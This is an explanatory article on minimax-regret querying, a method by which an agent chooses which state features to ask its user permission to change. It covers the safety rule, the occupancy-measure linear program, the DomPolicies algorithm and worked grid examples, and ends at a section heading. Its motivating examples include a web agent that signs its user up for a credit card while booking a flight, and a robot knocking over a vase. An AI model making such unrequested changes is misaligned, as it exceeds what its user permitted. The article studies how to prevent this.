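# Minimax-regret querying: how an agent chooses which state features to ask permission to change

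## The problem: an agent that may change only what it has been told it may change

Minimax-regret querying is a method for choosing which questions an agent should ask its user before it acts. The agent has a goal and knows how its surroundings work, but it does not know which parts of them the user would mind it changing. It changes only the parts the user has said it may change, though it can ask permission to change a few others. The method picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most value the agent could lose by asking that question instead of a better one. The method comes from *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, a 2018 paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh of the University of Michigan.

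Researchers call the unwanted changes negative side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such side effect in advance. Web agents have the same problem. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) describes an agent that should only book a flight but also signs its user up for a credit card to get a better deal.

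Singh first presented the Michigan work in a talk, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2017), at NeurIPS's *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* workshop on 9 December 2017. *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a three-page paper presented in July 2018 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, set out the problem and referred readers to the full paper, which appeared the same year at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), presented at the AAAI conference, addressed the harder case of an agent that starts out knowing no acceptable way to reach its goal.

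### The switch example

All of these papers use the same small example. An agent moves around a grid containing a carpet, three boxes (b1, b2 and b3), three doors (d1, d2 and d3) and a switch. It starts in the bottom-left corner. Door d1 is open, d2 and d3 are closed, the carpet is clean and the switch is on. The agent can step to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, open or close a door, move a box, walk over the carpet and toggle the switch. Every action is deterministic. The user asks the agent to turn off the switch as quickly as is safely possible, and says nothing about the carpet, boxes or doors.

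In the 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues draw four routes, here from quickest to slowest:

| Route | What the agent does | What it changes besides its own position and the switch |
|---|---|---|
| π1 | Walks across the carpet | Carpet (clean to dirty) |
| π2 | Enters through d1, moves b1 aside, opens d2 | b1, d2 |
| π3 | Enters through d1, moves b2 aside, opens d2 | b2, d2 |
| π4 | Enters through d1, walks up around all the boxes, opens d2 | d2 |

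Door d1 is already open, so walking through it changes nothing. Each route still changes something the user might care about. The boxes may hold fragile things, and the user knows what is in them but the agent does not. An open door might let a cat out. Box b3 and door d3 are not on any of the four routes.

### States, policies and value

Zhang and colleagues describe the task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. They write it as ⟨S, A, T, r, s₀, γ⟩.

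S is the set of states, where a state is a complete description of the world at one moment, and s₀ is the state at the start. A is the set of actions. The transition function T gives the probability T(s′|s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. In the switch example, every transition probability is 0 or 1. The reward r(s, a) is a number that scores taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. With γ at 1, it counts the same as an immediate reward.

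A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each action. Because nothing in the switch example happens by chance, a policy that always picks one action traces out a single route, and "policy" and "route" mean the same thing there. The value of a policy, V^π, is the total discounted reward the agent expects from following it from the start:

V^π = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

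where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The authors put no numbers on the example, but suppose that each step costs 1 and γ is 1. An eight-step route then has a value of −8 and a twelve-step route −12, so the agent prefers the shorter one by a margin of 4. Margins of this kind are what the agent stands to gain from a well-chosen question.

The process is also "factored", which means that each state is a list of feature values. In their conference slides, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) give a state that begins with robot location = initial location, door 1 = open, carpet = clean. The state space contains every combination of such values, so it grows quickly as features are added. Three doors, one carpet and one switch, with two values each, already make 32 combinations, not counting the possible positions of the agent and the boxes. Writing states as lists helps here because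 the agent and the user can talk about individual features. The user can say "the carpet may get dirty" without judging thousands of whole states one at a time.

The agent knows this entire model, including that crossing the carpet will dirty it and how many steps the crossing saves, but it does not know the user's wishes. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) instead studies an agent with an incomplete model, which pushes a box over a rug because the model omits the fact that boxes dirty rugs. That agent would have no reason to ask about the rug, so the Michigan method would not help it.

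### Free, locked and unknown features

The agent sorts the features into three sets. The free features, Φ_F^A, are those it knows it may change. The locked features, Φ_L^A, are those it knows it must never change, such as a priceless vase that the user has warned it about. The unknown features, Φ_?^A, are the rest. In the switch example, the user's request implies that the agent may change its own location and the switch, so these are free. The carpet, the boxes and the doors are unknown.

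The user divides features into only two sets, free (Φ_F^U) and locked (Φ_L^U), so every feature the agent is unsure about belongs to one or the other. With seven such features, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible versions of what the user wants.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent's knowledge, though incomplete, agrees with the user's:

Φ_F^A ⊆ Φ_F^U and Φ_L^A ⊆ Φ_L^U

The paper assumes the agent is right about any feature it believes to be free or locked. It also treats each feature as simply free or locked. A real user might attach conditions, such as letting a box move a short distance or an inside door stay open as long as the outside door is shut, but most of the paper sets these aside.

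The safety rule requires the agent to treat an unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. The agent may not enter any state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value, even temporarily. An agent that opens door d2, walks through and closes it again has therefore broken the rule. The safely-optimal policy is the one with the highest value among the policies that obey the rule, and the agent can find it by solving a linear program.

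The rule protects the user because a policy that obeys it changes only features in Φ_F^A. By the consistency assumption, all of those lie in Φ_F^U, so the policy never changes anything the user has locked, whichever of the 128 versions is the true one. This argument needs only the half of the assumption about free features. If the agent wrongly believed that a free feature was locked, it would take a needless detour or give up on a task it could have done, but it would not harm anything the user cares about. Wrongly treating a locked feature as free is much worse, because the agent may then change it. For example, if a user says "doors are fine" but forgets about the cat, the guarantee no longer holds.

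The rule also has a clear drawback. It forbids all four routes in the table, because each changes at least one unknown feature. Even when it permits a route, that route may be so slow that the user wonders what the agent is doing.

### Why not ask about everything, or charge for every change?

Zhang and colleagues argue against asking about every unknown feature at the start, which they call "unbearably tedious" for the user. In their account, the user left things unsaid for lack of time, patience or foresight, so they want the agent to be responsible for keeping questions few and simple. In the switch example, two of the seven answers would be useless, since no sensible route touches b3 or d3. In the 2020 paper's larger test grids, the user would have to rule on 40 carpets before the agent took a step.

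The other option is to ask nothing and penalise the agent for every change it makes. Zhang and colleagues discuss this only briefly. They read Amodei and colleagues as penalising all side effects, and contrast this with their own agent, which can talk to its user. That reading is a little narrow, because Amodei and colleagues list several approaches, including agents that work with a human to learn the human's goals. But the case against a blanket penalty is strong, and Amodei and colleagues make a large part of it themselves. If the penalty grows with the distance between the present state and the initial one, the agent will resist changes that other people make, and even changes that would happen anyway. If the comparison is with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, someone must define doing nothing, which is difficult for a robot holding a heavy box. The result also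 depends on how the designer represents the state, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing. And there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Saisubramanian and colleagues raise that last objection against a later penalty method, which may punish good side effects along with bad ones because it ignores human preferences.

In the switch example, suppose the agent incurs the same penalty for each feature it changes. The carpet route is the fastest of the four and changes only one feature, and no other route changes fewer, so the agent will choose it whatever the size of the penalty. A user who loves the carpet and does not care about doors will get a dirty carpet every time. The designer could set a higher penalty for carpets, but only by already knowing that this user cares about them, which the agent has not been able to find out. The agent can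 get that information directly by asking the user.

### Two situations in which the agent asks

The 2018 and 2020 papers start the agent off in different positions, and the difference decides what a good question is.

In the 2018 paper, the agent already has a permitted policy and is looking for a better one. Suppose the user has agreed to the agent opening d2. Route π4 is now available, but it is the slowest of the four, and moving a box would be quicker. The agent may ask the user a single query about at most k features, and the user answers "free" or "locked" for each. In the example on the paper's slides, k is 2. The agent asks whether it may move box 1 or box 2, and the user allows only box 1, which makes π2 available. If the user had refused both, the agent would still have had π4, so with a poor query it loses only the chance to ask a better one. Zhang and colleagues judge a query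 by its worst case, so they need no estimate of how likely each answer is.

In the 2020 paper, the agent starts with no policy that it knows is safe. Zhang and colleagues modify the layout, listing only the carpet route and the two box routes to the switch, and every route changes an unknown feature. The agent asks about one feature at a time and reconsiders after each answer, stopping when it has a permitted policy or can show that none exists. It can stop if the user says the carpet is free. It can also stop if the user refuses both the carpet and d2, and it then tells the user that it cannot reach the goal safely. Here the aim is to ask as few questions as possible on average, which does require probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent begins with an estimate of how likely each unknown feature is to be free. They count a policy as safe only if it also reaches the goal,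 because otherwise an agent that never moved would be safe.

Once the agent has found a permitted policy with the 2020 method, it can use the 2018 method to look for a faster one, if the user will tolerate more questions.

Saisubramanian and colleagues' 2022 article on the box and the rug blurs this division. It describes the 2018 agent as planning with every uncertain feature locked, carrying out the resulting policy if there is one, and asking the human if there is not.

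That is wrong about the 2018 paper. Its section on choosing queries is about how an agent can find a better safely-optimal policy than the one it already knows, and its experiments keep the left column and top row of every grid clear of carpets so that a permitted path always exists. The 2020 paper describes this as the major difference between the two, and adds that the earlier algorithms need a safe policy to start from. The confusion is understandable, because the 2018 introduction gives both reasons for asking, that no permitted policy may exist and that the existing one may be needlessly slow, and the switch example opens with all four routes forbidden. Still, the mistake matters to anyone thinking of using the method, because an agent built to the 2022 article's description would always take the long way round the boxes and never ask whether it may move one.

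## Planning without touching locked or unknown features

Once the agent has sorted its features, it must find the best policy that leaves every locked and unknown feature alone. Zhang and colleagues do this with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables. They prefer it to dynamic programming methods such as value iteration because extra constraints are easy to add. They follow Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

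### The linear program

The variables are occupancy measures. For each state s and action a, x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. With γ at 0.9, an action that the agent takes once, on its third step, has an occupancy of 0.9² = 0.81. In the 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues write the program in three lines, to which the fourth line below adds a condition they leave unstated:

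maximise Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

Σ_{a′} x(s′, a′) = γ Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) T(s′|s, a) + δ(s′, s₀), for every state s′

x(s, a) = 0, for every action a and every state s in S_Φ, where Φ = Φ_L^A ∪ Φ_?^A

x(s, a) ≥ 0, for every s and a

The first line is the value of the policy, since it multiplies each reward by the discounted number of times the agent collects it. The second line is the flow constraint, which lets the agent leave a state only as often as it enters it. Its left side is the total occupancy of state s′, and its right side is the discounted occupancy arriving from other states plus δ(s′, s₀), which is 1 if s′ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. The third line is the safety rule, where S_Φ is the set of states in which any feature in Φ differs from its initial value.

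*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) explicitly includes the fourth condition, that occupancies are nonnegative, in its version of the program. Safety depends on this condition. If occupancies could be negative, a positive occupancy for one action in a dirty-carpet state could cancel a negative occupancy for another, and the total would be zero even though the agent had crossed the carpet.

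To turn a solution into a policy, the agent divides each occupancy by the total for its state:

π(s, a) = x(s, a) / Σ_{a′} x(s, a′)

If the occupancies in some state are 0.6 for "left" and 0.2 for "right", the agent goes left with probability 0.75. This recovers the right policy because, for a fixed π and γ below 1, x is the only solution to the flow constraint. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same correspondence for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and shows that the safe occupancies form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. A linear objective always has a maximum at a corner, so standard solvers work here.

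The formula gives 0/0 for any state the policy never visits, so the agent's action there is undefined, which is harmless as long as the model is correct.

### A worked case

Suppose the agent can reach the switch in one step by crossing the carpet, or in two by a detour that changes nothing the user might mind. Each step has a reward of −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The model has four states: the start, a halfway point on the detour, and two end states, "done, carpet clean" and "done, carpet dirty". Once in an end state, the agent stays there forever with a reward of 0.

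The flow constraint gives four equations:

x(start, cross) + x(start, detour) = 1

x(halfway, go on) = 0.9 x(start, detour)

x(done clean, stay) = 0.9 x(halfway, go on) + 0.9 x(done clean, stay)

x(done dirty, stay) = 0.9 x(start, cross) + 0.9 x(done dirty, stay)

The last equation simplifies to x(done dirty, stay) = 9 x(start, cross). If the carpet is locked or unknown, the safety rule sets the left side to zero, so x(start, cross) must be zero too. The rule directly forbids only the dirty state that follows the crossing. The agent would begin the crossing in a clean state, so it is the flow constraint that rules the crossing out.

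| | Carpet free | Carpet locked or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| x(start, cross) | 1 | 0 |
| x(start, detour) | 0 | 1 |
| x(halfway, go on) | 0 | 0.9 |
| x(done clean, stay) | 0 | 8.1 |
| x(done dirty, stay) | 9 | 0 |
| Value | −1 | −1.9 |

The occupancies in each column add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − 0.9), a useful check on an implementation. The difference in value, 0.9, is how much the agent would gain from the user's permission to cross the carpet.

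Many planners end the run as soon as the agent reaches its goal and never create a state for the world afterwards, which causes a bug in this example. Without the state "done, carpet dirty", no constraint applies to x(start, cross), so the program returns −1 with a plan that dirties the carpet. The 2018 test grid would not reveal the bug if stepping on a carpet is what dirties it, because the switch is in a row that never has carpets. The model should therefore include the final state. With γ at 1, as in those tests, a final state that loops back to itself makes the flow equation unsolvable, so the final state should have a single action with no successor state.

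### What the zero constraint rules out

Occupancy counts visits at any time, so the constraint forbids even temporary changes, which can be needlessly strict for a door. Zhang and colleagues sketch a fix that treats the door as a "revertible" feature, which the agent may change as long as it restores it by the end of the episode. In the linear program, this means adding the time to the state and forbidding only the final states in which the door is open. This makes the program larger, because it needs a separate copy of every state for each time step.

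The constraint also rules out any policy with some chance, however small, of making a forbidden change, because an expected number of visits can be zero only if the probability of a visit is zero. This holds with discounting too, since at γ = 0.9 a visit fifty steps away still counts for about 0.005. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove the equivalent result for deterministic systems, that a controller is safe exactly when its discounted risk is zero. The agent can therefore misjudge how likely it is to slip on to the carpet and still stay off it, provided its model gives the slip some probability above zero.

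If almost any movement carries some small risk, the rule may leave the agent nothing to do. Zhang and colleagues mention that a designer could then cap the occupancy of forbidden states instead of setting it to zero. But a cap above zero can let the agent enter those states deliberately some of the time. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives an example where the agent reaches a certain state with probability p, and only an action that incurs a cost earns a reward there. With a limit of c on the expected cost, the best policy takes that action with probability c/p. Similarly, if the limit on x(done dirty, stay) is 0.9, the agent crosses the carpet one time in ten and its value rises from −1.9 to −1.81. A user who has locked the carpet would probably not see this as a slightly looser version of the same promise.

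### Requiring the agent to reach the goal

Now suppose the detour is blocked and the agent can wait at the start, again at −1 per step. The 2018 program still has a solution, which is to wait for ever, with a value of −10. Waiting changes nothing, so it obeys the safety rule. An agent that asks for help only when the program has no solution would never ask here.

To enforce the 2020 paper's condition that a safe policy must reach the goal, the designer specifies a set of goal states S_G, here those in which the switch is off, and a threshold δ_G:

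Σ_{s∈S_G, a} x(s, a) ≥ δ_G

Waiting gives the goal states zero occupancy, so it is no longer feasible. The program now has no solution, so the agent knows it must ask about something.

δ_G needs to be chosen carefully because, with discounting, it limits how many steps the agent can take to reach the goal. Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.9 and δ_G = 0.1 in their tests. If a run ends when the agent arrives, an arrival after n steps contributes 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 0.1 at n = 22, so the limit is 21 steps. If the agent stays in the goal state and keeps accumulating occupancy, the limit is 43 steps. Any safe route over the limit counts as no route at all. Crossing the larger of the two test grids from corner to corner takes at least 18 moves even without walls, so a designer who enlarges the map should lower the threshold.

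The requirement can also be very weak. In the worked case with the detour open, if waiting carries no penalty, the agent prefers not to move, and δ_G = 0.1 requires it to set off only about once every 800 steps. The tests avoid this problem because they reward only turning off the switch. Where the reward includes penalties for travel, δ_G has to be high enough to make the agent go.

### Other ways to enforce the rule

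In the 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues list three alternatives to putting the constraint in a linear program: removing unsafe actions, penalising unsafe states heavily, and solving the problem approximately.

Removing actions keeps the guarantee if the designer removes those that make a forbidden state unavoidable later, as well as those that lead straight to one. Massiani and colleagues point out that an agent can be in an acceptable state from which it can no longer avoid failure. For example, a robot at the top of a ramp that ends on the carpet has not dirtied anything yet, but it will once it starts rolling. The designer therefore has to delete the step on to the ramp, then any step that leads unavoidably to that one, and so on until there are none left to delete. The linear program's flow constraint rules out these steps automatically.

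Researchers call a system that restricts an agent's actions in this way a shield. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) build one by estimating, for each state, the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. They avoid linear programming, which they regard as too slow for large problems. They prove that every policy inside the shield stays within the allowed risk, as long as the designer knows the parts of the model that matter for safety. The Michigan agent meets that condition because it knows its whole model.

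A heavy penalty on forbidden states can also work. Unlike the blanket penalty on side effects, it applies only to features the user has not freed. In the worked case, suppose the agent receives a one-off penalty P if it arrives with the carpet dirty. Crossing is then worth −1 − 0.9P and the detour −1.9, so any P above 1 keeps the carpet clean. Massiani and colleagues prove that in deterministic systems, if there is a limit on how long an unavoidable failure can take to occur, some finite penalty always makes the best policy safe. In theory, a larger penalty does no harm.

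It is hard to know how large the penalty must be. Massiani and colleagues' threshold grows with 1/γ^T, where T is the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the failure. At γ = 0.9, that factor is about 8 for a delay of 20 steps and 194 for 50. The threshold also depends on the layout. A penalty of 5 is more than enough while the detour is open, but if someone blocks the detour, crossing is worth −5.5 and waiting −10, so the agent crosses. The penalty must also be larger when damage is unlikely. If a one-step shortcut dirties the carpet once in 10,000 attempts, the penalty must exceed 10,000 to rule it out. They concede that designers often cannot compute the minimum, and that an enormous penalty can make the problem numerically unstable.

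Approximate solvers give up the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues name feature-based approximate linear programming and constrained policy optimisation, which can handle larger problems but may lose safety, optimality or both. Simão and colleagues describe the guarantees of such policy-search methods as "certain (though not hard)". These methods may not perform better in practice either. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple penalties outperformed constrained policy optimisation.

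### How the problem grows

The linear program has one variable for every pair of state and action, so it grows as fast as the state space. The larger grid in the 2020 tests has 40 carpets and 100 cells, 20 of which are walls. The 80 open cells and 2⁴⁰ combinations of clean and dirty carpets make about 88 trillion states, before counting the switch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the exact program can be intractable for large problems.

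The final plan often involves far fewer states. Any state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed has zero occupancy, so the programmer can leave it out, as long as they also remove the actions leading to it. If the user has freed none of the 40 carpets, only 160 states remain (80 cells, each with the switch on or off). Freeing a carpet need not add states, because its condition affects neither movement nor reward, but freeing a box does, because moving it opens or closes a path.

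This saving is much smaller while the agent is deciding what to ask, because it must solve the program many times to work out what it would do if various unknown features were free.

### Why a bad question cannot make the agent unsafe

The agent acts only on the last of these solutions. Zhang and colleagues stress that their search algorithms produce a question, and that safety depends on how the agent finds the policy it then carries out. After the user replies, the agent updates its three sets of features and solves the program again, with zero occupancy for any state where a feature that is still locked or unknown has been changed.

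A question cannot lower the value of the plan. If the user says a feature is locked, the constraints stay the same, because the agent already treated the feature as locked. If the user says it is free, some constraints disappear. Every policy available before is still available, so the best one is at least as good. In the worked case, asking about the carpet either leaves the value at −1.9 or raises it to −1, and asking about a box in another room leaves it at −1.9. This assumes that the user's answers are true.

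The agent can therefore use a crude model or an approximate solver to decide what to ask, as long as it uses an exact method to compute the policy it executes. If the agent starts without a safe policy, poor questions waste the user's time, because the agent may have to ask about every unknown feature before it finds a safe policy or establishes that none exists.

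## Finding the unknown features worth asking about

Some of the seven unknown features in the switch example could never affect the agent's plan, and the agent can identify them before it asks anything. It solves the linear program under different answers the user might give and notes which unknown features the resulting policies change.

### Dominating policies and relevant features

Suppose the user would lock some set Φ of the unknown features and free the rest. Let Π_Φ be the set of policies that change nothing in Φ and nothing the agent already knows to be locked. Zhang and colleagues call the best policy in Π_Φ a dominating policy. It is the policy the agent would follow if it knew those answers. The set of all dominating policies is

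Γ = { argmax_{π ∈ Π_Φ} V^π : Φ ⊆ Φ_?^A }

Many different sets Φ lead to the same policy, so Γ often contains far fewer policies than there are sets. For any policy π, Φ_rel(π) is the set of unknown features that π changes. A feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it, and Φ_rel is the set of all relevant features.

The idea comes from research on agents that are unsure of their reward. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function the user might have. The Michigan agent, by contrast, knows its reward and is unsure only about permissions.

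The values below are invented for illustration. The table adds a fifth route, π0, so that the agent has a permitted fallback.

| Policy | Unknown features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| π1, across the carpet | carpet | −2 |
| π2, moving b1 | b1, d2 | −4 |
| π3, moving b2 | b2, d2 | −5 |
| π4, around the boxes | d2 | −6 |
| π0, a long detour | none | −10 |

All five are dominating policies because each is the best available for some set of answers. For example, π0 is the best if the user locks both the carpet and d2. The relevant features are therefore the carpet, b1, b2 and d2.

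Box b3 does not appear in the table because the agent never needs to ask about it. Whatever the user says about the other features, the best policy with b3 free leaves b3 where it is, so the agent could follow the same policy if b3 were locked. Permission to move b3 therefore gains the agent nothing. The same argument covers door d3, and also d1, since no route gains by closing d1. A refusal doesn't help either, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper, learning that an irrelevant feature is locked does not help the agent prove that no safe policy exists.

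Relevance depends on the task and the layout. Box b3 may look exactly like b1, and if the switch were behind d3, d3 would probably be relevant. Current language models are poor at telling relevant features from irrelevant ones. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, paired hidden facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that do not. Three of the four models they tested uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that did not, and the fourth asked almost no questions.

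### The algorithm

Computing Γ directly from its definition would take 128 linear programs, one for each possible set of answers. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, DomPolicies, builds Γ and Φ_rel together and needs only five. Here it is in slightly condensed form:

```
 1  Γ′ ← ∅;  Φ′_rel ← ∅;  checked ← ∅;  β ← ∅
 2  agenda ← all subsets of Φ′_rel that are not in checked
 3  while agenda is not empty:
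 4      Φ ← a smallest set in agenda
 5      if β has no pair (L, R) with L ⊆ Φ and Φ ∩ R = ∅:
 6          π ← best policy with Φ locked, all other unknown features free
 7          if π exists:
 8              add π to Γ′, (Φ, Φ_rel(π)) to β, and Φ_rel(π) to Φ′_rel
 9          else:
10              add (Φ, ∅) to β
11      add Φ to checked
12      agenda ← all subsets of Φ′_rel that are not in checked
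13  return Γ′ and Φ′_rel
```

Line 1 creates four empty stores. Γ′ holds the dominating policies found so far, and Φ′_rel holds the unknown features those policies change. The agent uses "checked" to track the locked sets it has dealt with, and β to avoid solving programs whose answers it already has. On line 2, the empty set's only subset is itself, so the agent begins by locking nothing.

Line 4 takes the smallest set first. Line 6 solves the linear program with Φ locked, along with any features the user has already forbidden. All other unknown features must be free, including those not yet in Φ′_rel, so that the agent can discover new ones. The three-page version by Zhang and colleagues mentions freeing only the features already in Φ′_rel. A programmer who followed that wording and kept the rest locked would get π0 from the first program, add no features, and stop.

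Line 8 records a new policy and the features it changes. Line 10 runs when no policy satisfies the constraints. Line 11 must apply to skipped sets as well as solved ones, or the agent would keep picking the same smallest set forever. Line 12 rebuilds the agenda. Each new relevant feature doubles the number of subsets, and the loop ends when no subsets are left to check.

### The pruning rule

Line 5 is the pruning rule. In each pair (L, R), L is the set of features the agent locked, and R is the set of unknown features that the resulting policy changed. Suppose the next set, Φ, contains all of L and none of R. Locking more features can only remove policies, so no better policy becomes available. The earlier policy is still permitted because Φ locks none of the unknown features it changes. It is therefore also the best policy for Φ, and the agent can skip the program.

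When R is empty, the rule skips every set that contains L. If the policy found with L locked changes nothing, locking more features cannot block it. If no policy exists with L locked, none exists with more features locked.

On the switch example, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Set locked | Best policy | Pair added to β | Sets this pair lets the agent skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | π1 | (∅, {carpet}) | the seven non-empty sets without the carpet |
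| carpet | π2 | ({carpet}, {b1, d2}) | {carpet, b2} |
| carpet, b1 | π3 | ({carpet, b1}, {b2, d2}) | none |
| carpet, d2 | π0 | ({carpet, d2}, ∅) | {carpet, b1, d2}, {carpet, b2, d2} and all four features |
| carpet, b1, b2 | π4 | ({carpet, b1, b2}, {d2}) | none |

If the user allows the carpet to get dirty, the agent will cross it whatever the other answers are, so the first pair alone rules out seven sets. With the carpet locked, the agent moves b1, so locking b2 as well makes no difference. In total the agent skips 11 of the 16 subsets of the relevant features, the count Zhang and colleagues give. Their version of the example has no π0, but if no policy avoids both the carpet and d2, line 10 adds the same pair, ({carpet, d2}, ∅), and the count stays at 11.

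The order of the sets affects the amount of work but not the result. If the agent solved for {carpet, b2} before {carpet}, it would get π2 twice.

The pairs also show that some relevant features depend on others. Every policy that moves a box opens d2, so permission to move b1 or b2 is useless unless the user also allows the agent to open d2.

### Proof that the algorithm finds every dominating policy

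Zhang and colleagues prove that the agent has found the best policy for a user who would lock b3, even though it never solves a program with b3 locked. They argue by contradiction, but a direct proof also works.

Let L be any set of unknown features, and let π be the best policy with L locked. Split L into A, the features in Φ′_rel when the algorithm finishes, and B, the rest. Let π′ be the best policy with only A locked.

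1. A is a subset of Φ′_rel, so the agent has checked it. Either it solved the program for A and found π′, or it skipped A because it already had π′. In both cases, π′ is in Γ′.
2. Every unknown feature that π′ changes is in Φ′_rel, because line 8 put it there. No feature in B is in Φ′_rel, so π′ changes nothing in B.
3. Since π′ changes nothing in A or B, it is permitted when the whole of L is locked. Locking B as well as A cannot make a better policy available, so π′ is the best policy with L locked. Therefore π = π′, and π is in Γ′.

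For a user who would lock the carpet, b3 and d3, A is {carpet} and B is {b3, d3}. The best policy with only the carpet locked is π2, which changes neither b3 nor d3, so it is also the best policy for this user. If no policy exists with A locked, none exists with L locked either, so the agent has nothing to find.

The algorithm also returns only dominating policies, as Zhang and colleagues note in their slides. Each policy in Γ′ is the best for some locked set, which makes it dominating by definition.

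Step 3 assumes that the best policy is unique. If two policies tie, the agent still has an optimal policy for every set of answers, but it may count a feature as relevant only because the solver happened to pick the route that changes it. Ties are probably common in the 2020 tests, because the only reward is for turning off the switch and all routes of the same length have the same value. A designer could subtract a tiny amount from a policy's value for each unknown feature it changes, so that the solver picks the tied route with fewer changes.

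### How many programs the agent has to solve

In the worst case the agent solves 2ⁿ programs, where n is the number of relevant features. This happens, for example, when n carpets lie in a row and each has its own short detour. Every choice of locked carpets then gives a different best route, and the pruning rule never applies. With 10 carpets the agent solves 1,024 programs, and with 40 it solves about 1.1 trillion.

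Other layouts need far fewer programs. Zhang and colleagues describe two examples with n carpets in which the agent solves only n + 1. In one, the best route crosses only carpet c1. If c1 is locked, the next best crosses only c2, and so on, so the agent locks the carpets one after another. In the other, the agent solves one program with no locks and one for each carpet locked alone, and the pruning rule then rules out every other subset. A corridor with n carpets and a single clean detour around all of them behaves like this, because locking any one carpet sends the agent on the detour. A third example, with three carpets, needs programs for four of the eight subsets.

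Zhang and colleagues say that in their tests the number of relevant features can be considerably smaller than the number of unknown ones. The 2018 tests may not show much of this difference. They use ten carpets on a 6 × 6 grid, and stepping on a carpet carries no penalty while stepping on any other cell carries a penalty of up to 1, so the agent has a reason to use carpets wherever it can. Zhang and colleagues note that layouts with very few relevant features were rare. A real house, with furniture in rooms that the agent has no reason to enter, would probably have a larger share of irrelevant features.

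Regan and Boutilier found a similar pattern in their work on uncertain rewards. When they increased the number of states from 4 to 64, the average number of nondominated policies rose only from about 3 to 11. But when they kept 64 states and increased the number of uncertain reward parameters, the average rose from 2 policies with two parameters to 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. The eight-parameter cases took over 22 hours on average.

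### Shortcuts and what they cost

When there are too many relevant features, the agent can settle for an incomplete search. That cannot make it unsafe, but it may miss the best question.

If the agent may ask about only k features, it cannot use policies that change more than k unknown ones. With k = 1, for example, no single answer can permit π2 or π3. Zhang and colleagues suggest using k to skip such policies but do not say how. The obvious method, discarding each such policy and the features it changes, can end the search too early. With the carpet locked, line 6 returns π2. If the agent discards π2 and its features, Φ′_rel contains only the carpet, and the search ends without finding π4, which the agent could use if it had permission to open d2. The agent could instead keep b1 and d2 in Φ′_rel, but then it would still solve all five programs.

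A better way is to add the limit to the program itself. The agent then solves three programs, which return π1, π4 and π0. However, counting changed features requires yes-or-no variables, so the programs are no longer linear and are harder to solve. The limit does no harm if the agent has only one query. If the user later accepts another query, the agent has to search again, because b1 becomes worth asking about once d2 is free.

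If the user is certain to give the same answer for every box, the agent can treat the boxes as one feature and ask about only one. In the switch example, this leaves three relevant features and four programs. Policy π3 drops out because a user who locks b1 also locks b2.

Grouping needs more care than the other shortcuts because it can affect the policy the agent carries out. Suppose b1 contains books and b2 contains glasses. If the user allows changes to b1 and the agent concludes that b2 is free too, it may break the glasses. Zhang and colleagues require the correlation to be guaranteed. A designer who only suspects a correlation can still use it to choose the question, as long as the agent treats as free only the features the user named.

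In their largest 2020 tests, with 40 carpets, Zhang and colleagues stop the search after five seconds and choose a question from what the agent has found. Because the agent takes small locked sets first, it tends to miss the policies that matter to a user who refuses many requests. If it stops after four programs in the switch example, it misses only π4. It then has no reason to ask about d2 without also asking about a box, although permission for d2 alone would raise the value of its plan from −10 to −6.

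For their own problem, Regan and Boutilier prove that if the missing policies could add at most ε to the best value under any possible reward, the calculated minimax regret is wrong by at most ε. In their tests with 256 states, the error fell below 2% after 500 policies. Their original method could not determine ε, but their later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, gives an algorithm that calculates a bound on it at every step.

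Zhang and colleagues give no such bound for DomPolicies, but the agent can derive one because extra locks never raise the value. Suppose it already knows π0 and stops after solving two programs, one with no locks and one with only the carpet locked. It has not solved for {carpet, b1}, but the best value there must lie between −10, the value of π0, and −4, the value with only the carpet locked. The true value is −5. For those answers, an undiscovered policy could therefore be worth at most 6 more than π0. The agent can calculate the same gap for any other set of answers and keep searching where the gap is largest.

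## Scoring a question by its worst-case regret

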